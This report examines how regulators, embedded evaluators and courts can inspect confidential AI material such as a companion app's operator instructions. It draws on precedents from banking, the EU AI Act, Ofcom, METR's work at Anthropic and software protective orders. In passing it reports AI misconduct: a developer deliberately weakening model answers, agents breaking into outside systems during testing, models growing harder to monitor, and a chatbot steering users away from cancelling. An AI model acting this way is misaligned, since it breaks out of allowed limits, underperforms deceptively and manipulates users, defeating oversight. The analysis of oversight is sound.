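A national regulator checks the application and sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose, and the regulator decides whether to accept. This handles secrecy better than GSA's June draft did, because a company with a real secret can negotiate how researchers see it but can't block the request just by citing it.

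The Act could cover some operator instructions. X is large enough to be covered, so a researcher studying how Grok spreads false claims there could arguably request the instructions in use during a particular week. A regulator might decide whether they count as relevant data based on how closely the request was tied to a systemic risk. The rules would almost certainly not apply to Mira's maker, because few companion apps have 45 million users in the EU and a private chat with a character may not count as an online platform.

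## Inspecting without taking copies

Every researcher or official who receives a copy of Mira's instructions could leak it, and a copy on a government server can attract public records requests. An authority can reduce both risks by having inspectors read the text on the company's own computers, either on site or over a secure connection. In the United States, FOIA generally covers only records that an agency has created or obtained, so a journalist couldn't use it to obtain a prompt that an inspector only read on the company's screen. FOIA might still cover the inspector's own notes.

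### Resident bank examiners

Federal examiners have inspected American national banks since the 1860s. They can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. The largest have resident examiners, who follow a single bank all year and often have desks inside it. They read loan files, board minutes and the models the bank uses to predict its losses. A bank can show them confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else.

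Examiners can take copies when they need them, so the system protects secrets mainly by restricting disclosure afterwards. The examination report, the bank's rating and any criticisms are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the agency. The bank can't publish it, even if the rating is excellent, and FOIA has a separate exemption for it. The usual justification is that a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money all at once, and that bankers speak more frankly in confidence. Supervisors have occasionally leaked such material.

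This justification is weak for a companion app. If a regulator announced that Mira discourages people from cancelling, some users would leave, and that would be a good reason to announce it. An AI regulator could therefore have the same access as the examiners and still make its findings public.

Examiners who spend years inside one company may also come to see things its way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study how it supervised banks. His 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. Supervisors now rotate the heads of examination teams, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they stop examining it.

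### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. That April, a Federal Reserve review led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In November 2021, examiners had issued six findings about the bank's ability to raise cash in a crisis.

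The examiners had seen much of what was wrong. Barr concluded that they hadn't fully understood how serious the problems were as the bank grew, and hadn't made the bank fix them fast enough. They rated its overall condition satisfactory until the summer of 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, and hadn't finished it when the bank collapsed. Barr also blamed a change in Fed policy that had encouraged supervisors to gather more evidence before acting.

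When the bank's model showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank more than its own limits allowed, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. The measured risk fell, although the bank was no safer. An inspector who looked only at the latest version of the model would have seen a bank within its limits. Similarly, someone inspecting Mira's instructions needs to see the earlier versions and the reasons for each change.

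Confidentiality made the delay easier because depositors and investors couldn't see the open findings, so they couldn't ask why the Fed had left them open. A regulator that inspects operators in private should probably set itself deadlines in advance. For example, it could give an operator five days to remove an unlawful instruction, then describe the practice publicly if the instruction is still in place.

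### Regulation AT and traders' source code

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed extending routine inspection to source code. Its Regulation AT would have required firms that trade by algorithm to keep a history of their code and let the CFTC and the Justice Department inspect it on the same terms as ordinary business records, without a subpoena (a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest in court).

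Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable asset and that a thief could use it to predict their trades. They also doubted that the government could keep it safe. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the subpoena was an important legal protection and that the agency shouldn't bypass it for convenience. In November 2016 the agency offered a compromise that would require staff to get either a subpoena or a vote of the commissioners, but the industry still resisted. Giancarlo became chairman the next year, and the agency withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

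The firms had reason to worry, since a stolen trading algorithm can lose its value overnight. Banks have secrets too, but they accept examination as a condition of being banks. The CFTC was asking for a new power over firms that had never agreed to it, many of which weren't registered with the agency. An AI regulator that wanted to read every operator's instructions without giving a reason would be in a similar position. It might do better to start with a narrower power, such as inspection after a certain number of complaints.

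### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has adopted much broader powers for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying if the documents the Commission has received don't settle the question. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies what access the Commission can demand.

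That access can include the source code, the model's weights and the computers that host it. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, and the wording doesn't rule out more. Each demand for access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and specify the tools, components, conditions and deadline. The developer can't impose technical restrictions that would seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds.

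The Commission can also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while it interacts with the model. The regulation doesn't define this phrase, but it presumably covers changing the text that surrounds a user's message. An inspector could ask a question, delete one line of the instructions and ask the question again. Because the model's answers vary by chance, the inspector would need to repeat this many times before attributing a difference to the deleted line.

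This kind of access could have helped settle whether Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came from its instructions or its trained model. A regulator could have tested the running system without the three lines of instructions that xAI blamed, then tested a competitor's model with those lines added.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record the visit, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. If the developer could read the inspectors' questions in those logs, it might work out what they suspected and change the model before the inspection ended.

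Outside experts may do the work on the Commission's behalf. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically excludes an expert. Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their security. It can choose them through an open call or appoint them directly from the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent advisers. The same regulation also creates closed reading lists for a company's outside lawyers and experts when the Commission is considering a fine.

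A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same fines apply to false, incomplete or misleading answers (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Industry's objections

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft in April. It called the access "unlimited" and warned that employee-level access would go far beyond similar EU laws. It wanted the Commission to try documents first, then questions through the API, and to demand deeper access only as a last resort.

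The association has a point about the order, because the AI Act tells authorities to request only what is strictly necessary. But an evaluation through the API alone would miss a lot. It would have shown inspectors that Claude Fable 5 gave poor answers to some questions about building AI, but probably not that Anthropic had deliberately weakened those answers.

CCIA Europe's objection to switching off logs seems stronger. Developers need logs to detect intruders, and the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to protect those models from attack. If a secret leaked after an inspection, logs would also help to show who had opened the file. CCIA Europe suggested a controlled environment for evaluations, with the logs left on. Another solution would be to keep the logs on but give the Commission the only key to them until the evaluation ended. The final text allows either, since the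 Commission may switch off only what it needs to.

The association also complained that developers couldn't formally object to an expert, and that one expert might evaluate several competitors. The final regulation lets a developer submit written concerns about an expert's qualifications or independence, but those concerns are grounds for ending an appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't qualify. It doesn't stop experts from working on competitors' models. Experts who do so could spread secrets, but they would also recognise unusual practices more easily than experts who had seen only one company's model.

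The Commission's draft gave developers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final version gives them at least 21 days, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks.

### Questions first, access later

The Commission has so far relied on written questions. It made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mostly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office.

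After incidents that summer, the AI Office put harder questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into three outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it isn't certain the Act covers models that escape during testing.

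In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to move from requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. Its writers worried that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. There is no public sign that the Commission has used its power to inspect a model from the inside, so nobody knows how well employee-level access works when the company doesn't want to give it.

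### Why Mira is mostly out of reach

The regulation applies to general-purpose models, and Mira is a product built on one. Cornelißen tells businesses that put Claude or GPT into their own products that these powers give them no new duties. The Commission could examine the developer's filters and routing, but it couldn't use the regulation to demand the template from Mira's maker. Operators' instructions pass through the developer's or host's computers, so an inspector there might technically be able to see them, but reading them without a separate legal reason would be hard to reconcile with the rule that authorities request only what is strictly necessary.

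When one company makes both the model and the product, as xAI does with Grok, Article 75 of the AI Act lets the AI Office supervise the product as well as the model.

National authorities inspect other products. Article 74(13) lets them read the source code of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, only if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and have already tried testing and documents without getting an adequate answer. This rule is much closer to what CCIA Europe wanted. Authorities have had little chance to use the power because the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to 2027 and 2028.

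Mira probably isn't a high-risk system. The Act's list includes emotion recognition systems only if they use biometric data such as a face or voice, so a text chat wouldn't count. A version that detected sadness in a user's voice might count. Even then, an authority could probably get the operator instructions more easily as documentation than as source code.

### Ofcom's power to watch

Britain's Online Safety Act comes closest to inspection without copies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online service to let it watch remotely as the service's systems and algorithms run. It can also order a test and watch the results as they appear. Ofcom can interview staff, audit a company, enter business premises with seven days' notice or a warrant, and appoint an outside specialist to report on the company.

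A live demonstration has an advantage over a filing because it lets the regulator see a hidden instruction together with its effect. An Ofcom official could tell the operator to open the current template, start a chat as a user whose subscription ends in three days, and say goodbye to Mira. This would take a few minutes, and the official wouldn't need to take the text away. But the operator would still control the computer, so it could show a version prepared for the visit.

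In Ofcom's best-known case about its information powers, it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to answer written requests, including one for its assessment of illegal content. Ofcom hasn't publicised any similar case about remote viewing. The threat of a visit may help it get written answers, but the 4chan case shows that this threat means little to a company with no British office.

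The Act also has a gap for companion apps. As passed in 2023, it covers search engines, pornography, and services where users can encounter each other's content. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that this includes chatbots that users create and share with others, and chatbots that search several websites. A private conversation between one user and Mira could fall outside the Act.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

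While governments were still asking written questions, two developers agreed to give outsiders access. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators read the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

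Anthropic can't veto what this team publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI (2026), in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, said each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

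| Who inspects | Why the company lets them in | Who controls what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | The law requires it | The agency, which normally publishes nothing about a particular bank |
| European Commission | It can order access and fine a developer that refuses | The Commission, after hearing the developer's claims of secrecy |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement | METR, but Anthropic can redact |
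| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreement | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |

A delay could matter more for operator instructions than for research on models, because users would get no warning while a harmful instruction was still in use.

The first large study done this way shows both what such access achieves and how much can stay hidden. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times over eleven weeks to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

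METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. California's SB 53 requires a similar description of redactions, but the company writes it. METR's description is more trustworthy because METR had read the redacted material and had no secret to protect.

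METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had.

The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of a company's openness, because giving reviewers less access can also reduce redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic redacted nothing. However, they had seen only the internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

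### Whether an invited guest can be an inspector

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he announced the plan in September. Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Bank examiners have the government's authority, while Anthropic can ask METR to leave. Gyges also argued that METR's roughly 35 employees couldn't oversee a company with thousands, and that METR has social and financial ties to the industry. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but uses its models for free.

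Gyges went too far in suggesting, without good evidence, that the plan was an attempt to sabotage real oversight. The disagreement with Anthropic that METR published also counts against the idea that METR's staff would only say what their hosts wanted to hear. But the criticism about authority is correct, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to stop doing something. The evaluators also become another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed two attacks on its systems in 2026, though it believes neither reached sensitive information.

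Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised a different problem. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an auditor has no agreed standard to check a company against. If the evidence also stays private, the public must rely on the auditor's judgement, and other researchers can't use the evidence to develop better standards. This objection is weaker for operator instructions, because an inspector needs very little theory to explain what is wrong with, for example, an instruction for Mira to hide the cancellation steps.

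The AI Office is now considering how arrangements like METR's could fit into European supervision. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on when a developer may redact or delay a report and who should decide whether evaluators are qualified.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies by law instead of by invitation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Companies couldn't remove these evaluators for writing an unwelcome report, but the evaluators would still depend on company staff to explain what they were looking at.

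### The flight software that regulators didn't fully understand

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, show the danger of that dependence. They killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but the law lets it delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had a unit of employees who acted for the FAA, and the agency delegated more of the 737 MAX's approvals to that unit as the project went on.

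MCAS changed during those years. Boeing first designed it to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A safety analysis sent to the FAA still listed the limit as 0.6 degrees. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. Information about it was scattered across documents and teams. The panel thought FAA technical staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had known all the details.

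This was partly because two Boeing technical pilots misled the FAA group that decides what training pilots need, as Boeing admitted in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. The group removed MCAS from its report, so many pilots had never heard of the program. But the panel's findings suggest that the FAA could have had a poor understanding even if Boeing had been honest, because delegation had spread the knowledge among people who each saw only a part.

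The FAA had the legal right to see everything about Boeing's MCAS flight-control software, but it lacked someone outside Boeing who understood the whole system and knew that the amount MCAS could move the stabilizer had increased from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Avoiding the same gap with a chatbot would mean giving one inspector responsibility for the instructions, memory, filters and routing together, and requiring the operator to point out any change that makes an earlier safety test out of date.

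### A visit to Mira's maker

Resident inspectors make sense for a handful of large developers, but not for thousands of operators. Short remote visits would need fairly few staff. Sending two inspectors for one day a year to each of 5,000 operators would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time staff at 220 days each. Writing reports and following up problems might double that. A regulator could avoid most of this work by visiting only operators with many complaints or many young users, plus a small random sample so that no operator could be sure of avoiding inspection.

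The visit should begin with little or no warning. Ofcom's seven days' notice is reasonable for entering an office, but it gives an operator far too long to alter a text file. The inspectors would first order the operator to preserve the current and past versions of its instructions. They would then choose a recent conversation themselves and ask to see the instructions behind it, instead of accepting whichever file the company opened.

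If the inspectors left without any copy, they would find it hard to prove later what they had read. The company could deny that the line about cancelling ever existed, and the inspectors would have only their notes. They could instead copy the two or three lines that seemed unlawful and leave the rest with the operator, under the preservation order. They could also record a hash of the whole text, a short code that would be different if anyone changed a single character. A thief would learn nothing useful about Mira's personality from the hash, but if the case went to court, the inspectors could use it to check whether the file the company produced was the one they had seen.

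## Court protective orders and confidentiality rings

A user who sues Mira's maker can get Mira's instructions without waiting for a regulator to inspect them. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, even if it is a trade secret. The judge can issue a protective order that lets named people read the material, but only for that case. Courts have long used these orders to let one company's lawyers and experts read another's software, and regulators could copy many of the terms.

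### Reading code in a locked room

Suppose the user hires a software expert to read Mira's instructions. The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers Silicon Valley, sets out the next steps in its template *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*.

The company first labels what it is handing over. A guide for judges from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the template's three tiers. The lowest is for ordinary confidential papers, the next is for "attorneys' eyes only" material, and the strictest is for source code. In *ITRenew, Inc. v. Blancco Technology Group et al*, a case in the same court, the strictest tier also covered revision histories and specifications that describe a program's algorithms in detail. Operator instructions would arguably fit that wording, but the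 order should name them and their revision history to avoid a dispute.

The user's lawyers must then send the company their expert's CV and list of past clients, and the company can object to the expert. Under the order in the Northern District of California's *Perrine v. Sega of America, Inc. et al* (2013), an expert couldn't be a past or current employee of either side or of a competitor, or be expected to become one.

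The expert reads the files on a computer with no internet connection, in a secured room, usually at the office of the company's lawyers. The files must be searchable. The company may watch through a window or from across the room, but only to check that nobody copies anything. The expert can ask for paper copies of limited portions needed for a court filing, a report or testimony, but not just to read them away from the computer. The template has no fixed page limit, though parties often negotiate one. The user's lawyers must lock up the printed pages, avoid scanning them, and keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

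The user's lawyers can't put any of this material in a public filing without permission. If they want to quote the cancellation instruction, they file it under seal and the judge decides whether it should stay secret. They can also challenge the company's confidentiality label, which the company must then justify. When the case ends, the lawyers have 60 days to return or destroy the material, but they may keep their own notes and briefs.

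People who have read the most sensitive material also can't help write patent applications on the same subject until two years after the case ends. That rule suits chip designers better than chatbot makers, because a competitor can reuse a prompt without patenting it. An order protecting prompts would need to separately bar these readers from writing instructions for companion apps.

The terms on page limits and offline computers would also need changing. Page limits make sense for a program with a million lines, but Mira's whole template might fit on six pages, and the lawyers could argue that they needed all of them. An offline computer usually can't run the developer's model, so the expert could read an instruction but not test what it did. The company would have to provide a working copy of the chatbot on a closed connection.

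The security rules can also be confidential. *Case Protective Order* (2018), which a law journal reprinted from a federal case in central California, describes a "Secure Facility" and a "Secure Room", but most of the details are blacked out.

### Protective orders in AI lawsuits

Courts have already adapted these terms to AI. In September 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI over copyright agreed to inspect its training data on an offline computer at the company's office. But reviewers who work on a company's machines depend on the company to preserve their work. In November 2024, the New York Times told a court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased work that the newspaper's experts had stored on a computer set up for a similar review. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folders and file names. It blamed the loss on a configuration change that the newspaper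 had requested.

No publicly known order from the AI lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 seems to set terms for system prompts by name. The OpenEvidence cases could have produced one, but they all ended before trial. For now, operators probably have to rely on the general confidentiality tiers in protective orders.

### A breath analyser and a DNA program

These reviews have found faults in software that authorities had already accepted. New Jersey used the Alcotest 7110, a breath analyser made by Dräger, to convict drunk drivers. After a group of defendants challenged the device, software firms for both sides examined its code. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court described a programming error that could produce a wrong result when a driver had to give a third breath sample. The court ordered the state to correct the error. It also required police to recalibrate the machines every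 six months instead of once a year, because the software adjusted its readings as a sensor aged.

The defendants' reviewers had also complained about thousands of departures from good programming practice. The court wasn't persuaded that these made the readings unreliable, and allowed the Alcotest to stay in use. The review had found one error that mattered, but by 2013 the state still hadn't put corrected software into use, and the court let police keep the machines while the state prepared to replace them. A reviewer working under a protective order can find a fault, but someone else has to make sure it gets fixed.

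The second case involved a function that apparently nobody outside the laboratory knew about. New York City's medical examiner had written the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing several people's DNA. It estimated how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the sample. A state commission approved it in 2010. In *United States v. Johnson* (2016), federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give its code to the defence under a protective order.

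The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation without alerting the analyst. The laboratory's published descriptions of its method didn't mention this step. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported that the laboratory had changed the program after the state approved it. The laboratory said the change didn't affect its basic method. That may have been true for most samples, but a defendant couldn't have checked without knowing that the step existed.

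The protective order stopped Adams from showing the code to other defendants, although the laboratory had used FST in more than a thousand cases. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the order at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica put the code online. By then the laboratory had replaced the program for new cases.

Toyota's engine software also passed an official review before private experts criticised it. In 2011 the US road safety agency reported that NASA engineers had found no electronic cause for cars accelerating out of control. Michael Barr, an expert witness for crash victims, later studied the code in a guarded room with no internet access. He told an Oklahoma jury in 2013 that a software failure could leave the throttle open. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the car's main computer had one kind of protection against memory errors. Toyota disputed that its software had caused the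 crash in that case, but the jury found against the company. Barr's testimony is public, but his full report remains confidential.

### Who gets to see the code

Courts do not always order disclosure. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court heard the case of a man charged with murder partly on evidence from TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses mixed DNA samples. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to let the defence inspect the code under its own conditions, including an automatic $1 million penalty for mishandling it. The trial judge had refused to order any access beyond that offer.

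The appeals court reversed that decision. It reasoned that a program based on sound science could still give wrong answers if programmers had made a mistake in coding it. Published tests of the program hadn't settled the matter, partly because people connected with Cybergenetics had written many of them. The court pointed to errors reviewers had found in other programs, including FST. If prosecutors chose to rely on new software of this kind, the defence could examine the code and records of bugs, tests and changes under a suitable protective order.

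The defence first had to show a "particularized need". The court told judges to consider whether the request had a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it was; how well a protective order could protect the company; and anything unusual about the case. Secrecy therefore affected the terms of access but wasn't enough by itself to refuse it.

Other courts have been less willing to order disclosure. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court allowed TrueAllele evidence although the defence hadn't seen the code, because it considered the published tests sufficient. That argument would be weaker for operator instructions, since a test of last month's prompt may not apply to this month's.

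The requirement to show need can also be hard to meet, because the person asking may not know what is wrong until they see the file. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest a solution for automated decisions such as screening job applicants. A company can publish its system's error rates without revealing how the system works. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or mostly in one direction, the company would have to explain why or disclose more. Something similar could work for Mira. If users whose subscriptions were about to renew took three times as long to cancel as everyone else, a judge would have a good reason to order access to the instructions, even if no one had leaked them.

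### 84 chemical notices, or several hundred

In all these cases, the software's owner could take part in the argument over access. But a company whose secrets are already in a regulator's files may learn about a lawsuit only after a judge has ordered the secrets released. This happened in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Zeldin*, a dispute over the EPA's premanufacture notices for new chemicals.

*EPA's Secret Chemical Problem Unveiled* describes how the legal organisation Earthjustice and EDF examined 204 of about 1,100 applications the EPA received between August 2016 and April 2019. They believed the agency was withholding information it had to publish, including parts of health and safety studies. Their complaint, which Earthjustice filed in March 2020, quoted a 1983 EPA statement that public participation can't be effective without meaningful information (Earthjustice, 2020).

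The two sides then spent years arguing about what evidence the court should see. In 2021 they were still negotiating over whether the EPA's actions had produced a formal record, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2021). *Judge Rules EPA Must Publish More Information About Chemicals Under Review* (Budryk, 2024) describes a ruling for EDF in what appears to be the same suit. On 24 December 2025 the judge ordered the EPA to give the groups complete, unredacted notices by 23 March 2026, under a protective order.

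*CBI in the Crosshairs* (Berger and Estreicher, 2026), by lawyers at Keller and Heckman, a firm that represents chemical companies, describes the order's terms. Showing the notices to the groups doesn't waive any claim of secrecy. Each side must file a sealed and a redacted version of any brief that discusses the notices, and the judge will close hearings where they come up. The groups must return or destroy the documents within 90 days of the end of the case. Unlike an "attorneys' eyes only" order, this one lets the groups themselves receive the secrets, as well as their outside lawyers. That is easier to defend here than between competitors, because EDF doesn't make chemicals.

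Sources differ on how many notices the order covers. Keller and Heckman's *TSCA CBI Claims Face Heightened Litigation and Imminent Expiration Deadlines* (2026) gives "several hundred" notices and thousands of attachments. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Asks Court for Time to Address Arkema’s Trade Secret Concern* (2026) and Bergeson's *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy and it is* (2026) both give 84. The smaller number is probably correct. Berger and Estreicher's slides use the larger one for what the groups requested, and Keller and Heckman's summary may have confused the request with the order.

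The EPA began notifying the companies on 23 January, and gave each 30 days from receipt to sue. Arkema, a chemical manufacturer, received two notices in February and went to court on 13 March (Bloomberg Law, *Arkema Asks Court to Bar EPA From Releasing Its Trade Secrets*, 2026). Arkema argues that the EPA would violate TSCA's secrecy provisions by handing over the company's unredacted filings. The EPA then asked for more time, and the judge moved the deadline to 22 May so that everyone could try to resolve Arkema's concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Court Delays Release of Chemical Information from Arkema, Others*, 17 April 2026).

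The May deadline also moved. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported a new date of 24 July and predicted another extension. Nothing public since then shows that the groups have received the notices or that the court has decided Arkema's case.

Bergeson, a lawyer who works on chemical regulation, criticized the December order because the EPA and the groups negotiated it without the companies whose secrets were at stake. She also objected that it is less strict than the agency's own rules for handling such material and gives a company no satisfactory remedy if someone reveals a secret by accident. She thought much of the information was irrelevant to the groups' complaint.

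Her point about the negotiations seems right, because the EPA had much less to lose from weak terms than Arkema did. Her point about relevance is harder to assess. Nobody can tell whether the EPA redacted too much of a safety study without seeing the redacted text. But the groups may not need a company's customer list or production method for that, and the judge could have let them start with the studies. TSCA allows disclosure under a court order if the EPA notifies the company first, so Arkema can't rely on secrecy alone.

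A regulator that held operator instructions could face the same kind of suit. A consumer group might argue that the regulator had redacted too much of Mira's prompt, and ask for the full text to prove it. The regulator should tell the operator as soon as someone requests the file, before agreeing to any terms. But the operator would probably have less reason than Arkema to fight. The EDF case has lasted more than six years, and few prompts from 2020 would still be worth hiding.

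### The European version

A similar arrangement in European law, called a confidentiality ring, lets a closed list of outside lawyers and experts read an unredacted file. The European Commission adopted one for AI in Article 8 of the regulation that also sets out its inspection powers. It applies when the Commission plans to fine the developer of a general-purpose model and has sent it preliminary findings. The developer needs to see the evidence to defend itself, but some of it may be other companies' secrets.

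Two groups therefore receive different versions. The developer's own staff get the documents mentioned in the findings, with secrets removed. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read nearly everything in the file without redactions. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance, and none of them can be its employees. They can't show the documents to anyone outside the ring, including the developer, or use them for anything except this case and related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission decides whether they read the documents electronically or at its offices. In exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them, if the likely harm to the document's owner outweighs the developer's need for it.

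The outside readers may find something the developer has to see to answer it. They can ask the Commission, within one week of getting access, for a version they can share with the developer or for more people to be admitted to the ring. The Commission grants either request only if it is essential to the defence.

The rule on later jobs is looser than the Californian ban on patent work. A reader can join the developer or another company in the same market after the investigation, but if they do so within three years, both the reader and the developer must tell the Commission. The reader must also confirm that they no longer have access to the file and will keep its contents secret.

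An operator's own instructions could end up in such a file. Suppose Mira's maker complained to the Commission that a developer had secretly changed a filter, and attached Mira's template as proof. Under Article 9, a company that volunteers a document agrees that the Commission may give access to it under these rules. The developer's outside lawyers could then read the template, although the developer would normally see only a redacted copy. The Commission can require Mira's maker to justify each redaction and describe what it removed. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission may treat the redacted text as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose text the company has marked as secret, the company has a week to object.

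Article 8 protects the developer's right to defend itself. It doesn't give access to researchers or to users who say a chatbot harmed them, and the Commission's internal documents stay closed to everyone.

### Evidence that stays in one case

Protective orders work fairly well at letting a few people read a secret, but those people usually can't warn anyone else. In 2019 Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of American lawsuits over defective products from the previous 20 years. It found that judges had sealed evidence about public health or safety in about half of them, and had given no explanation in 85 percent of those cases. One example was West Virginia's suit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin. The case settled in 2004, and evidence about how the company had marketed the drug stayed sealed for years while the opioid epidemic grew.

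Reuters' figures don't show that every sealed document would have saved lives if published. Protective orders also make companies more willing to hand over files, because they know competitors won't see them. Without an order, the two sides might argue over every page, and the user suing Mira's maker might never get the instructions. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that judges may stop a newspaper from publishing what it learned only through discovery in a lawsuit to which it was a party.

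A protective order could let a regulator see evidence without making it public. In 2016 the US road safety agency recommended that protective orders and settlements include a clause allowing lawyers to send it safety information. The Consumer Product Safety Commission made a similar recommendation later that year. Goodyear's G159 tyre shows why such clauses are needed. Families sued the company for years over crashes of motorhomes fitted with the tyre, while court orders and confidential settlements kept much of the evidence secret. The road safety agency didn't open an investigation until the end of 2017. Goodyear denied that the tyre had a defect but recalled it in 2022.

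Some courts already ask about safety before they approve secrecy. In the Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Model Confidentiality Order*, the parties state that their case "does not present any public health or safety concerns". Lawyers in a suit over a chatbot that discouraged a suicidal teenager from leaving the conversation could hardly sign that statement, so they would have to request different terms. But this safeguard depends on the parties' honesty, and both sides may prefer secrecy once they have agreed on a settlement.

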